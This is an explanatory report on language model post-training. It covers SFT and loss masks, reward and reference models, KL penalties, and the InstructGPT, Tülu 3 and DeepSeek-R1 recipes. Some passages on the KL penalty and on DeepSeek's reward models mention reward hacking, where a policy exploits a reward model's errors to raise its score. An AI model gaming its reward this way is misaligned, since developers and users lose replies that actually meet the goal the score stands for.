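# Pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reward models and reference models in language model post-training: what each is and how to tell them apart

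## Which models and training stages does post-training involve?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it in two broad phases to make an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text over a very large body of general writing, much of it from the web. Post-training is all the training after that, and its purpose is to make the network answer questions and follow instructions. A post-training run can involve half a dozen models. Most of them start as copies of the same weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and the checkpoint saved at the end of pre-training is the base model.

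The names for these stages and models come from separate literatures, and they overlap. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers still sort the methods by historical label, although all the methods act on the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible replies. Some notation for those probabilities makes the rest easier to follow.

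### Tokens, probabilities and losses

A language model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and whatever part of the reply exists so far, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software that runs the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole reply y, made of tokens y_1 to y_T, is therefore a product with one factor per token:

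π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y_1 | x) · π_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π_θ(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

The subscript θ stands for the weights, and π stands for policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. Zhao and colleagues treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state in which the model picks it.

Suppose a reply has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the whole reply is their product, 0.09. Such products shrink fast as replies get longer (500 tokens at 0.8 each give about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹), so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In natural logs, the log-probability of the three-token reply is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41.

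The negative of this log-probability is the cross-entropy loss, which pre-training minimises. If the training text contains those three tokens, the loss on them is 2.41, or 0.80 per token. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually the first stage of post-training, minimises the same loss on example replies to prompts.

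The probabilities come from the network's last layer, the output head. *Definitions*, an appendix to a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes a language model's head as a linear projection from the network's internal vector to the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the head produces 100,000 scores, which are then rescaled into probabilities. Engineers can replace that head with one that produces a single number, leaving the other layers unchanged. With further training, the altered network becomes a reward model, which grades a finished reply, or a value model, which predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished reply.

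The last piece of notation compares two models. KL divergence measures how far one distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is how much more probable P makes an output than Q does, on a log scale, averaged over outputs drawn from P. If P splits two possible replies 80 to 20 and Q splits them 50 to 50, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. It is zero when P and Q are identical. Swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.22, so the order matters.

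### Stages, roles and outputs

The same checkpoint can be both an SFT model and a reference model, and much of the confusion about these models comes from treating their names as mutually exclusive. A name can describe the training that produced a checkpoint, its role in the current run, or its output. "Base model" and "SFT model" refer to stages of training. "Policy", "reference model" and "teacher" refer to roles. The policy is the model being trained; the reference model, usually frozen, is used to measure how far the policy has moved; and a teacher supplies token probabilities for the policy to match. "Reward model" and "value model" refer to outputs.

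The same model file can therefore have several names. On the first step of a typical reinforcement learning run, the policy and the reference model have identical weights, both copied from an SFT model, and all three are language models in terms of output. After a thousand steps, only the policy has changed. Roles aren't tied to training stages either, so a team can use the base model as its reference. Reward and value models are slightly harder to tell apart because both have a head that outputs a single number, and they differ only in what that number means.

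### A complete run: InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. The recipe is now historical, but it includes every kind of model in this report's vocabulary except the teacher. The team trained models of three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, or weights) and hired about 40 contractors to supply the human data.

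The contractors wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these replies to get the SFT model. Next, contractors ranked four to nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, and the team trained a reward model to score the better reply in each pair higher. Last, the team ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy produced a reply, the reward model scored it, and the algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable. The run used 256,000 replies in batches of 512, so each prompt came up about eight times.

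A reward model is an imperfect judge, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find its errors. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty, token by token. For a whole reply, the reward after the penalty was

r(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model, and β, which the team set to 0.02, is the price of moving away from it. Averaged over the policy's own replies, that log ratio is exactly the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. The value model, meanwhile, forecast the reward from the partial reply, so that PPO could tell whether a reply had turned out better or worse than expected.

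*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used two different SFT checkpoints, though summaries of its pipeline usually trace every later model to one. The main text of the longer version simplifies in the same way, saying that the reward model starts from the SFT model and that the KL penalty is measured against it. According to the appendices, the team trained a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. They started it from a GPT-3 model that they had tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and found that starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but it trained less stably and would have made reinforcement learning require much more compute. The policy and the reference model came from a separate SFT run, which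 made two passes over the example replies and mixed in 10 percent pre-training data. The SFT model in the paper's comparisons was trained for sixteen passes.

The models in the run, with those corrections:

| Model | Starting weights | Input | Output | During reinforcement learning | Released to users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (GPT-3) | Random | Text so far | Next-token probabilities | Not in use | Yes, through OpenAI's API |
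| SFT model (16 passes) | Base model | Prompt and reply so far | Next-token probabilities | Not in use; a baseline in evaluations | An earlier version, trained on part of the example replies, was |
| Policy | Separate SFT run (2 passes, 10% pre-training data) | Prompt and reply so far | Next-token probabilities | Trained | Its final checkpoint is the model meant for users |
| Old policy | The latest policy, copied for each batch | Prompt and reply so far | The batch of replies, with token probabilities | Frozen within a batch | No |
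| Reference model | Same checkpoint as the policy's start | Prompt and finished reply | Probability of each token in the reply | Frozen | No |
| Reward model (6B) | 6B GPT-3 tuned on public datasets | Prompt and finished reply | One score | Frozen | No |
| Value model (6B) | Reward model | Prompt and reply so far | Expected reward, as one number | Trained | No |

At the largest size, training a final model with 175 billion parameters involves policy, reference, reward and value models with 362 billion parameters in total.

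The reinforcement learning stage still used the base model's training data, though it no longer used the base model itself. The first reinforcement learning runs did worse than GPT-3 on public benchmarks, so the team added the ordinary next-token loss on GPT-3's pre-training text to each update, with eight pre-training examples for every reply the policy produced. The resulting model is the one called InstructGPT. Its reinforcement learning stage therefore included some pre-training, which shows that a stage's name only describes what mostly happens in it.

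In a side experiment, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* measures the KL penalty from the pre-trained GPT model and calls that model "the KL reward model". The name is confusing because the model was not a reward model in the table's sense. It was a language model that output token probabilities, and it had never been trained on preferences. It was a base model by training stage and a reference model by role.

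All of this took far less compute than pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues report that pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day by a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 and the final reinforcement learning model 60, or roughly 0.13 and 1.6 percent of the pre-training figure. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The prompts came mostly from users of OpenAI's API, which favours a model trained on such prompts, but the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. These compute figures date from 2022. Lambert reports in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that post-training compute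 has since grown rapidly, above all in the reinforcement learning stages.

### How the recipe changed

Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, kept SFT at the front and changed what followed. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and ran SFT on 939,344 prompts, some seventy times InstructGPT's number. They then used 354,192 preference examples for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 30,000 prompts for which a program, the verifier, can check the reply: mathematics problems with known answers, and instructions with testable constraints such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct reply earned 10 points and an incorrect one nothing, less a KL penalty. (The paper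 counts four stages, because it lists data curation as the first. Lambert's textbook counts three.)

Lambert and colleagues chose DPO in large part because it needed less compute. In a comparison on the same prompts, PPO with a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO's average scores were also slightly lower, but they had not tuned the reward model and acknowledge that PPO might have done better than DPO with more effort.

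Both later stages still use the policy and the reference model. For DPO, however, the team computed the reference model's log-probabilities once, in advance, and did not keep the model in memory during training. In the final stage, a verifier scored replies instead of a reward model. The team still trained a reward model because PPO needs a value model, and they followed InstructGPT in initializing it from a reward model's weights. They released that reward model alongside the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. On the team's own benchmark average, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 60.6 after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after the final stage. The final stage mainly improved skills the verifier could check, such as grade-school mathematics, where the score rose from 84.3 to 87.6.

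Lambert and colleagues call some of the preference data in this recipe "on-policy" because the SFT model wrote some of the replies. In reinforcement learning, the term is stricter and means data from the current version of the policy. *Definitions* records both usages, and the looser one is common in work on preference training.

With DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the order of the stages changed as well. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained a trial version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, with no SFT and with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so R1 itself took a longer route:

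1. SFT on thousands of reasoning examples, adapted from R1-Zero's output.
2. Reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT again, on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 of them were reasoning samples, which the team drew from the checkpoint that step 2 had produced and kept only where the answer was correct.
4. Reinforcement learning again, now with general requests and reward models as well as rules.

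In a recipe like this, "the SFT model" is ambiguous because SFT happens both before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek uses the neutral labels Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 for the intermediate checkpoints.

DeepSeek-AI trained R1 without a value model. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average, which replaces the value model's forecast. The team kept a reference model but replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps. It also trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, but used their scores only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. The team avoided trained reward models for reasoning problems, partly for the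 same reason.

By 2026 some laboratories had adopted a recipe with several branches. Lambert identifies the technical report on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, from January 2026, as the first to document it in its modern form. A general SFT stage produces a shared starting model. Copies of that model then go through more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, each in its own domain, to become specialists. The last stage, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, merges the specialists into one model. This model, the student, writes replies, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists, which act as teachers. Lambert gives nine specialists for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nemotron 3 Ultra goes through the merging stage twice, and Z.ai's GLM-5 has three stages of reinforcement learning before its merge. Lambert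 adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about the method. The developers of the most complex models do not publish their full recipes, so it is hard to say how far the pattern extends beyond the laboratories that publish theirs.

A recipe of this kind uses rewards mainly in the early stage, when each specialist is the policy in its own reinforcement learning run and a verifier or reward model supplies the reward. In the merging stage, the student is the policy, and it learns mainly from the teachers' token probabilities. A specialist's final checkpoint is therefore the policy in one run and a teacher in the next, with no change to its weights.

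## If pre-training and supervised fine-tuning use the same loss, how do they differ?

Pre-training and SFT differ in their data and starting weights far more than in their mathematics. Both minimise the cross-entropy loss, and SFT usually changes only which tokens count towards it. For a training sequence of tokens z_1 to z_T, one formula covers both:

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ_t m_t log π_θ(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1})

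Here m_t is 1 if token t counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and M is the number of tokens that count. The list of m_t values is called the loss mask. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a paper on a new network design, defines the mask for both stages. In pre-training, every token counts except the first, which has nothing before it. In SFT, only the assistant's tokens count, so the loss leaves out text from the user, tools and the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

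Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a prompt probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.25, and the two tokens of the reply 0.60 and 0.90. The losses on the six tokens are 2.30, 1.61, 0.69, 1.39, 0.51 and 0.11. Pre-training averages all six, which gives 1.10, while SFT averages only the two from the reply, which gives 0.31. The model and the text are the same in both cases, so a lower loss in SFT than in pre-training doesn't show that the model is better. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, found that base models also give the prompts in a common SFT dataset lower probabilities per token than the replies.

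A difference in loss masks can also confound a comparison between two SFT runs. *MathShikkha* (2026) therefore uses the same mask when it compares fine-tuning on answers alone with fine-tuning on worked solutions to mathematics problems in Bangla. The reported loss also depends on whether it is averaged over tokens or over replies. If one reply has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 990 tokens with a mean loss of 0.5, the average is 0.515 over tokens but 1.25 over replies.

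### From a conversation to a training sequence

The mask removes the prompt tokens' terms from the loss, but the network still processes the prompt as input. Since the reply's probabilities depend on the prompt, training also adjusts how the network represents prompts.

In code, the mask is usually a special label that the loss function skips. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a popular open-source training tool, gives this label as −100. Whether the prompt counts toward the loss depends on how the user stores the data. If prompts and replies are in separate fields, only the replies count by default. If each example is a single block of text, every token counts, and the tool computes exactly the pre-training loss. Every token also counts in a conversation stored as one list of messages, unless the user turns on the option to train only on assistant messages.

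Lambert explains that when a conversation has several turns, some teams compute the loss on every assistant turn and others only on the last. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reverses the mask and computes the loss only on the user's turns, which trains a model to imitate users.

Before any masking, software uses a chat template to turn the conversation into one string of tokens, with markers that show where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. When the model is in use, the prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces an end-of-reply token. That token has to count in the loss, or the model isn't trained on when to stop. Base models may have learned a different end token that closes a document. For Qwen2.5 base models, Hugging Face tells users to set the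 end token to the one in the chat template so that replies end correctly.

Examples vary in length, so both stages pack several into one sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. In pre-training, a long document may be split across batches, whereas SFT keeps each example whole. NVIDIA's *Stage 1*, a guide to the company's SFT pipeline, packs examples into bins of 4,096 tokens and then shifts the loss mask by one position. The network's output at each position predicts the next token, so the first token of the reply is predicted at the last position of the prompt and would be left out of the loss without the shift. Packed examples must also be kept separate, or the network would predict a reply with an unrelated conversation as context. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* therefore blocks attention across document boundaries and restarts the position count at each one.

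### Data, scale and purpose

Pre-training starts from random weights, while SFT starts from a network that can already continue text. SFT trains on example replies written by people or other models. According to Lambert, human-written sets of about 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release, but large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. He estimates that training a strong starting model takes around a million prompts, with quickly diminishing returns after that.

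Pre-training uses far more data than SFT. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training and 45 billion in all of post-training, less than 1 percent as many. A first SFT run can be far smaller than even that. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was pre-trained on 11 trillion tokens, and the team's first SFT mixture had 76 million.

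Batches also get smaller. Lambert reports that OLMo 2 7B used batches of 1,024 sequences in pre-training and 256 in post-training. Learning rates, which set the size of each update, are usually lower in SFT; Chatterjee and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for most of their models. But teams that train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, use higher rates, so you can't reliably identify the stage from the learning rate.

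Pre-training typically goes through most of its text once or a few times, while SFT often repeats its examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's SFT model was trained for sixteen passes, though its loss on held-out replies began to rise after the first, a sign of overfitting. Further passes still improved the reward model's scores and human ratings, and OpenAI's team chose its final SFT model by reward score.

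These results are compatible because the held-out loss measures how probable the model makes one person's exact words. Suppose a prompt has two good replies and one bad one, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. If the held-out data contains the two good replies equally often, the mean loss per reply is 0.80. After more training, the probabilities might be 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The loss has risen to 1.97, but the model now gives the bad reply one time in a hundred instead of one in ten. The example shows that the loss can rise while the replies improve, though OpenAI's team didn't test whether this happened in InstructGPT.

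SFT is meant to make a model answer questions, and the base model may already have the facts it needs. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, the result of full post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped. The example replies used in SFT also shape the style of the answers. Hugging Face's team fine-tuned an earlier SmolLM model on WebInstruct, a dataset that turned out to be mostly science, and the model answered "How are you?" with equations, so the team had to add a set of everyday conversations.

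### Experiments on the loss mask

Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention, and several groups have tested it. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets, once with the prompt left out of the loss and once with it included, except for the template's markers. Including the prompt raised the average score over 18 conventional benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.5 points for every dataset. It helped most where prompts were long and replies short. On one such dataset, the share of replies that an AI judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model rose from 4.4 to 9.8 percent. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, the share hardly changed (33.1 against 32.9 percent).

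Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. After training on LIMA, the model that also learned from prompts had a higher loss on its training replies (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on replies from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). They computed all four losses over replies only, so the comparison is fair. But the lower loss on new data didn't come with a higher win rate on LIMA, which again suggests that this loss is a weak guide to reply quality. They offer their method as guidance for small datasets, not as a general replacement.

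Prompt tokens can also count partially toward the loss. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) trained 60 models, using two versions of Llama, three datasets and ten prompt-token weights from 0 to 1. The weight had a statistically significant effect for the dataset with short replies, where replies averaged about a twelfth of the prompt's length and the fitted curve put the best weight at 0.24. They found no significant effect for the two datasets with longer replies, but their statistical model had trouble converging on those. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered a prompt weight setting, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024.

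Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They also varied the weight on the reply, and trained 525 models, one for each combination of five base models, three datasets and 35 pairs of weights. The usual mask did not have the best average score for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and weighting prompt and reply equally had the best score for one. The best pair of weights beat the usual mask by 6.55 percent on average.

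Never coming first is weaker evidence against the usual mask than it appears. If all 35 pairs of weights were equally good and chance decided each winner, any given pair would still have about a 65 percent chance of never coming first in 15 comparisons. Chatterjee and colleagues also chose the best weights on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, which inflates it. Even so, six of the 15 combinations gained more than 10 percent, which is probably too much for selection alone to explain. The other nine gained less than 5 percent.

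The papers also disagree about when to include prompt tokens in the loss. Shi and colleagues and Huerta-Enochian and Ko found the benefit where replies are short, while Chatterjee and colleagues report that the best prompt weight rises with the length of the reply relative to the prompt. But their correlation is based on only three datasets, and its value, 0.5, is the weakest positive rank correlation possible with three points. The first two papers have better evidence. Masking the prompt is a reasonable default for long replies, but giving it some weight is worth trying for small datasets with short replies.

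More recently, *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) proposed a method that computes the loss on only some of the reply tokens and shortens the prompt to the tokens most useful for predicting them.

### How much SFT changes a base model

Shi and colleagues tested the base model as well as their fine-tuned ones, so their results show how ordinary SFT, with the prompt masked, changed Llama 2 7B. For MT-Bench, an AI judge rates conversations out of 10. The win rate is the share of replies preferred to the older OpenAI model's.

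| Model | Average of 18 benchmarks | MT-Bench | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 49.32 | 1.16 | 0.01 |
| After SFT on LIMA (1,030 examples) | 48.79 | 4.77 | 33.06 |
| After SFT on a subset of Dolly (9,229 examples) | 45.54 | 4.33 | 21.54 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's own assistant | 49.15 | 6.63 | 79.04 |

Training on a thousand examples barely changed the benchmark average but greatly improved the model's performance in conversation. Training on nine times as many examples from another source hurt the benchmark average more and improved conversation less. Shi and colleagues also added a KL penalty to keep the model's probabilities close to the base model's. This protected the benchmark average, but staying so close to the base model also kept the model from becoming an assistant. On a harder version of the preference test, the penalty reduced the LIMA model's win rate from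 2.58 to 0.06 percent, almost back to the base model's 0.01 percent.

Part of the jump comes from format, since a base model that keeps writing after its answer will lose almost any comparison. A good prompt can fix some of this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, GPT-3 did better when its prompt included examples of how to respond, though still worse than the SFT model. Adding those examples cut InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 from 85 to 71 percent.

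Chatterjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in probabilities when they compared base models with versions fine-tuned under the usual mask. The average probability of the training replies was largely unchanged, except in Mistral 7B. The probability of the prompts fell, even though the loss excluded them. The stable average for replies is consistent with the large change in behaviour, because averaging over whole replies can hide large changes in a few tokens, such as the first words or the end marker.

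Results like these support the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that SFT mainly teaches it a style of answering. But SFT can also teach a procedure. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, invented an arithmetic in which symbols stand for numbers in a scrambled order. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,048 worked solutions for 20 passes. Models that saw only solutions working forwards from the start reached nearly 100 percent on new problems suited to that method, but 60 to 65 percent on problems that called for working backwards. Models trained only on backward solutions showed the reverse pattern. The example replies had determined which method each model could use. (The starting checkpoint, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the "base pre-trained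 model", was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that had already been through post-training.)

### Cases on the boundary

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as intermediate in data and compute, and says it aims to strengthen particular skills, such as mathematics and coding, while keeping general ability. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly comes from an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training that mixes specialised data, often including instructions, with general text.

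Mid-training has no agreed definition, so people classify the same training differently. Lambert includes mid-training in post-training, but the final base checkpoint for the OLMo models comes after mid-training, according to *How2Everything* (2026). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* counts 3.2 trillion of SmolLM3's tokens as mid-training, while Hugging Face includes them in the model's 11 trillion pre-training tokens.

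A base model may therefore have trained on a lot of instruction data. The mid-training mixture for *Olmo 3* (2025) has 100 billion tokens, of which 5 billion come from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions, and 1.1 billion from data that had already been used for SFT in Tülu 3. That is about eighty times the size of SmolLM3's first SFT mixture.

This makes it harder to tell what post-training adds. *How2Everything* scored successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on a benchmark of how-to instructions. The score was 1.59 after pre-training, 6.39 after mid-training and 5.96 after post-training. This is one small model on one benchmark, but comparing only the released base and assistant models would have missed the large gain during mid-training. For the same reason, a base model given reinforcement learning "without SFT" may already have trained on example replies.

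Pre-training can also reappear during reinforcement learning, as it did for InstructGPT. That version of the algorithm, called PPO-ptx, adds the term γ E[ log π_θ(z) ] to the average reward after the KL penalty, where the texts z come from the pre-training data and γ sets the term's weight. The term protects general abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. It greatly reduced the drop in public benchmark scores, and contractors liked the replies about as much as those from the version without it.

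Reinforcement learning could also be used for pre-training. A developer could let a network write out reasoning before it predicts the next words of a web page, and reward it when the prediction is right. The method would be reinforcement learning, but the text and purpose would be those of pre-training.

Other supposed marks of SFT fail too. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes SFT on 25 billion tokens for 12 passes, which comes to 300 billion tokens, twice the 150 billion of Olmo 3 7B's mid-training. Prompt tokens count in its loss. (A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and "mask" in that literature means hiding a token from the network's input.)

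The definitions that cover all these cases depend on the starting weights and on what most of the data is for. Pre-training builds a general predictor of text, usually from random weights, and still counts as pre-training when a small share of the text is instructions. SFT starts from a trained network and fits it to replies chosen as examples of how it should answer, whether or not the prompts count in the loss. Mid-training is a gradual transition between them. Readers can infer little about what a base model has learned from the term "mid-training" alone, so they need to check the data mixture.

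## What does a reward model compute that a language model does not?

A reward model computes a score for a finished reply, which it learns to do from people's choices between replies. Its structure is nearly the same as a language model's, and a few lines of code convert one into the other.

### From token probabilities to a score

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls a language model's output head the unembedding matrix and the rest of the network the backbone. The backbone turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. The unembedding matrix has one row of weights for each token. If the hidden vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the matrix has about 410 million weights.

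Engineers build a reward model in four steps:

1. They copy a language model, usually one that has already been through SFT.
2. They replace the unembedding matrix with a single row of weights, w, as long as the hidden vector (here 4,096 weights).
3. They run the prompt and the finished reply through the network and take the hidden vector h at the reply's last token. The score is r(x, y) = w · h.
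4. They train the network on pairs of replies to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one.

The score comes from the last token because the network processes text from left to right, and only the hidden vector at that token depends on the whole reply. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the new row of weights started at random values, so the scores were meaningless until the model was trained on pairs of replies.

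### The Bradley–Terry loss

A label in the data records which of two replies someone preferred, but not how good either one was. To learn scores from such labels, developers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. In this model, each item has a positive strength p, and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item three times as strong as another wins three comparisons in four, on average.

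Lambert derives the training loss from this. Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r be any number, positive or negative. The probability that the better reply wins is then

P = e^(r_better) / ( e^(r_better) + e^(r_worse) )

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_better) gives

P = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(r_better − r_worse) ) = σ( r_better − r_worse )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training should make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative log of that probability:

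L = −log σ( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) )

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to the reply a person preferred and 0.2 to the other. The difference is 1, the preference probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. If the person had preferred the other reply, the probability would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313. An update raises the preferred reply's score and lowers the other's. The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to one minus the probability, so in this example it is almost three times as large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order (0.731 against 0.269).

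Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.2 and leaves the probability and loss unchanged, so a single score has no absolute meaning. The constant can differ between prompts because the loss only compares replies to the same prompt. The loss therefore doesn't make a score of 3 on one prompt comparable with a 3 on another. Before reinforcement learning, InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that the contractors' example replies averaged zero, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt is meaningful because it is the log odds that one is preferred to the other. Doubling the scores to 2.4 and 0.4 doubles that difference and raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881.

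The Bradley–Terry model also loses information. If 60 percent of annotators strongly prefer reply A and 40 percent strongly prefer B, the best-fitting difference in score is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The difference would be the same if every annotator were nearly indifferent and picked A 60 percent of the time. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent all three preferences.

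Some developers have tried to use the strength of each preference. Lambert reports that when Meta trained Llama 2's reward models, it subtracted a margin from the score difference and used a larger margin for clearer preferences. With a margin of 3, the example's loss would rise from 0.313 to 2.127, so training would push the scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

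Human disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4 percent of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6 percent of the time. The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons, so the models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

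Reward models also overfit easily. When OpenAI's team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass, because each reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also meant running each reply through the network only once. One pass over the data is still the usual practice, but it may be too cautious. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with different settings. Of the best models for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data, eight had trained for two passes.

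### Two losses called cross-entropy

Papers call both the reward model's loss and the language model's loss "cross-entropy", and both are the negative log of the probability given to the correct option. For a language model, the options are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and each token included in the loss adds one term. For a reward model, the options are two replies, and each pair adds one term. The values of the two losses therefore aren't comparable. A language model that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.51 per token, while a reward model that gives every reply the same score has a loss of 0.69 per pair.

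SFT uses only replies worth imitating, whereas training a reward model also requires the worse reply in each pair. Fifty pairs of 500-token replies contain 50,000 reply tokens but provide only 50 labels for the reward model.

A reward model's scores, unlike a language model's probabilities, don't have to sum to 1, so a reward model can score many answers highly at once. For example, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues includes the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A language model can't give all seven a probability above one seventh, but a reward model can give them all the same high score. The benchmark tests for this by checking that every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and that the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Long replies also have tiny probabilities under a language model, however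 good they are, while a reward model's score doesn't automatically fall with length.

A reward model can't write anything because it has no token probabilities to sample from. It can only choose among replies that another model has written. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N replies and the user gets the one with the highest score, with no change to either model's weights.

### Value models, process reward models and verifiers

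Several other models and programs grade replies. Suppose a model answers the prompt "What is 12 × 15?" in three steps: 12 × 10 = 120, 12 × 5 = 50, and 120 + 50 = 180. The final answer is right only because the errors in the second and third steps cancel out. The table shows what each grader would ideally produce, using invented numbers.

| Grader | Output | Trained on | Result for this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
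| Reward model | One score, at the end of the reply | Pairs of better and worse replies | 0.4, which means something only next to another reply's score |
| Outcome reward model | Probability, at each token, that the final answer is right | Replies labelled correct or incorrect | A high probability, since the label would be "correct" |
| Process reward model | A grade at the end of each step | Steps labelled correct, neutral or incorrect | Correct, incorrect, incorrect |
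| Value model | Expected reward, at each token | Rewards for the current policy's replies | 0.7 after the first step, if the policy earns a reward of 1 from there 70 percent of the time |
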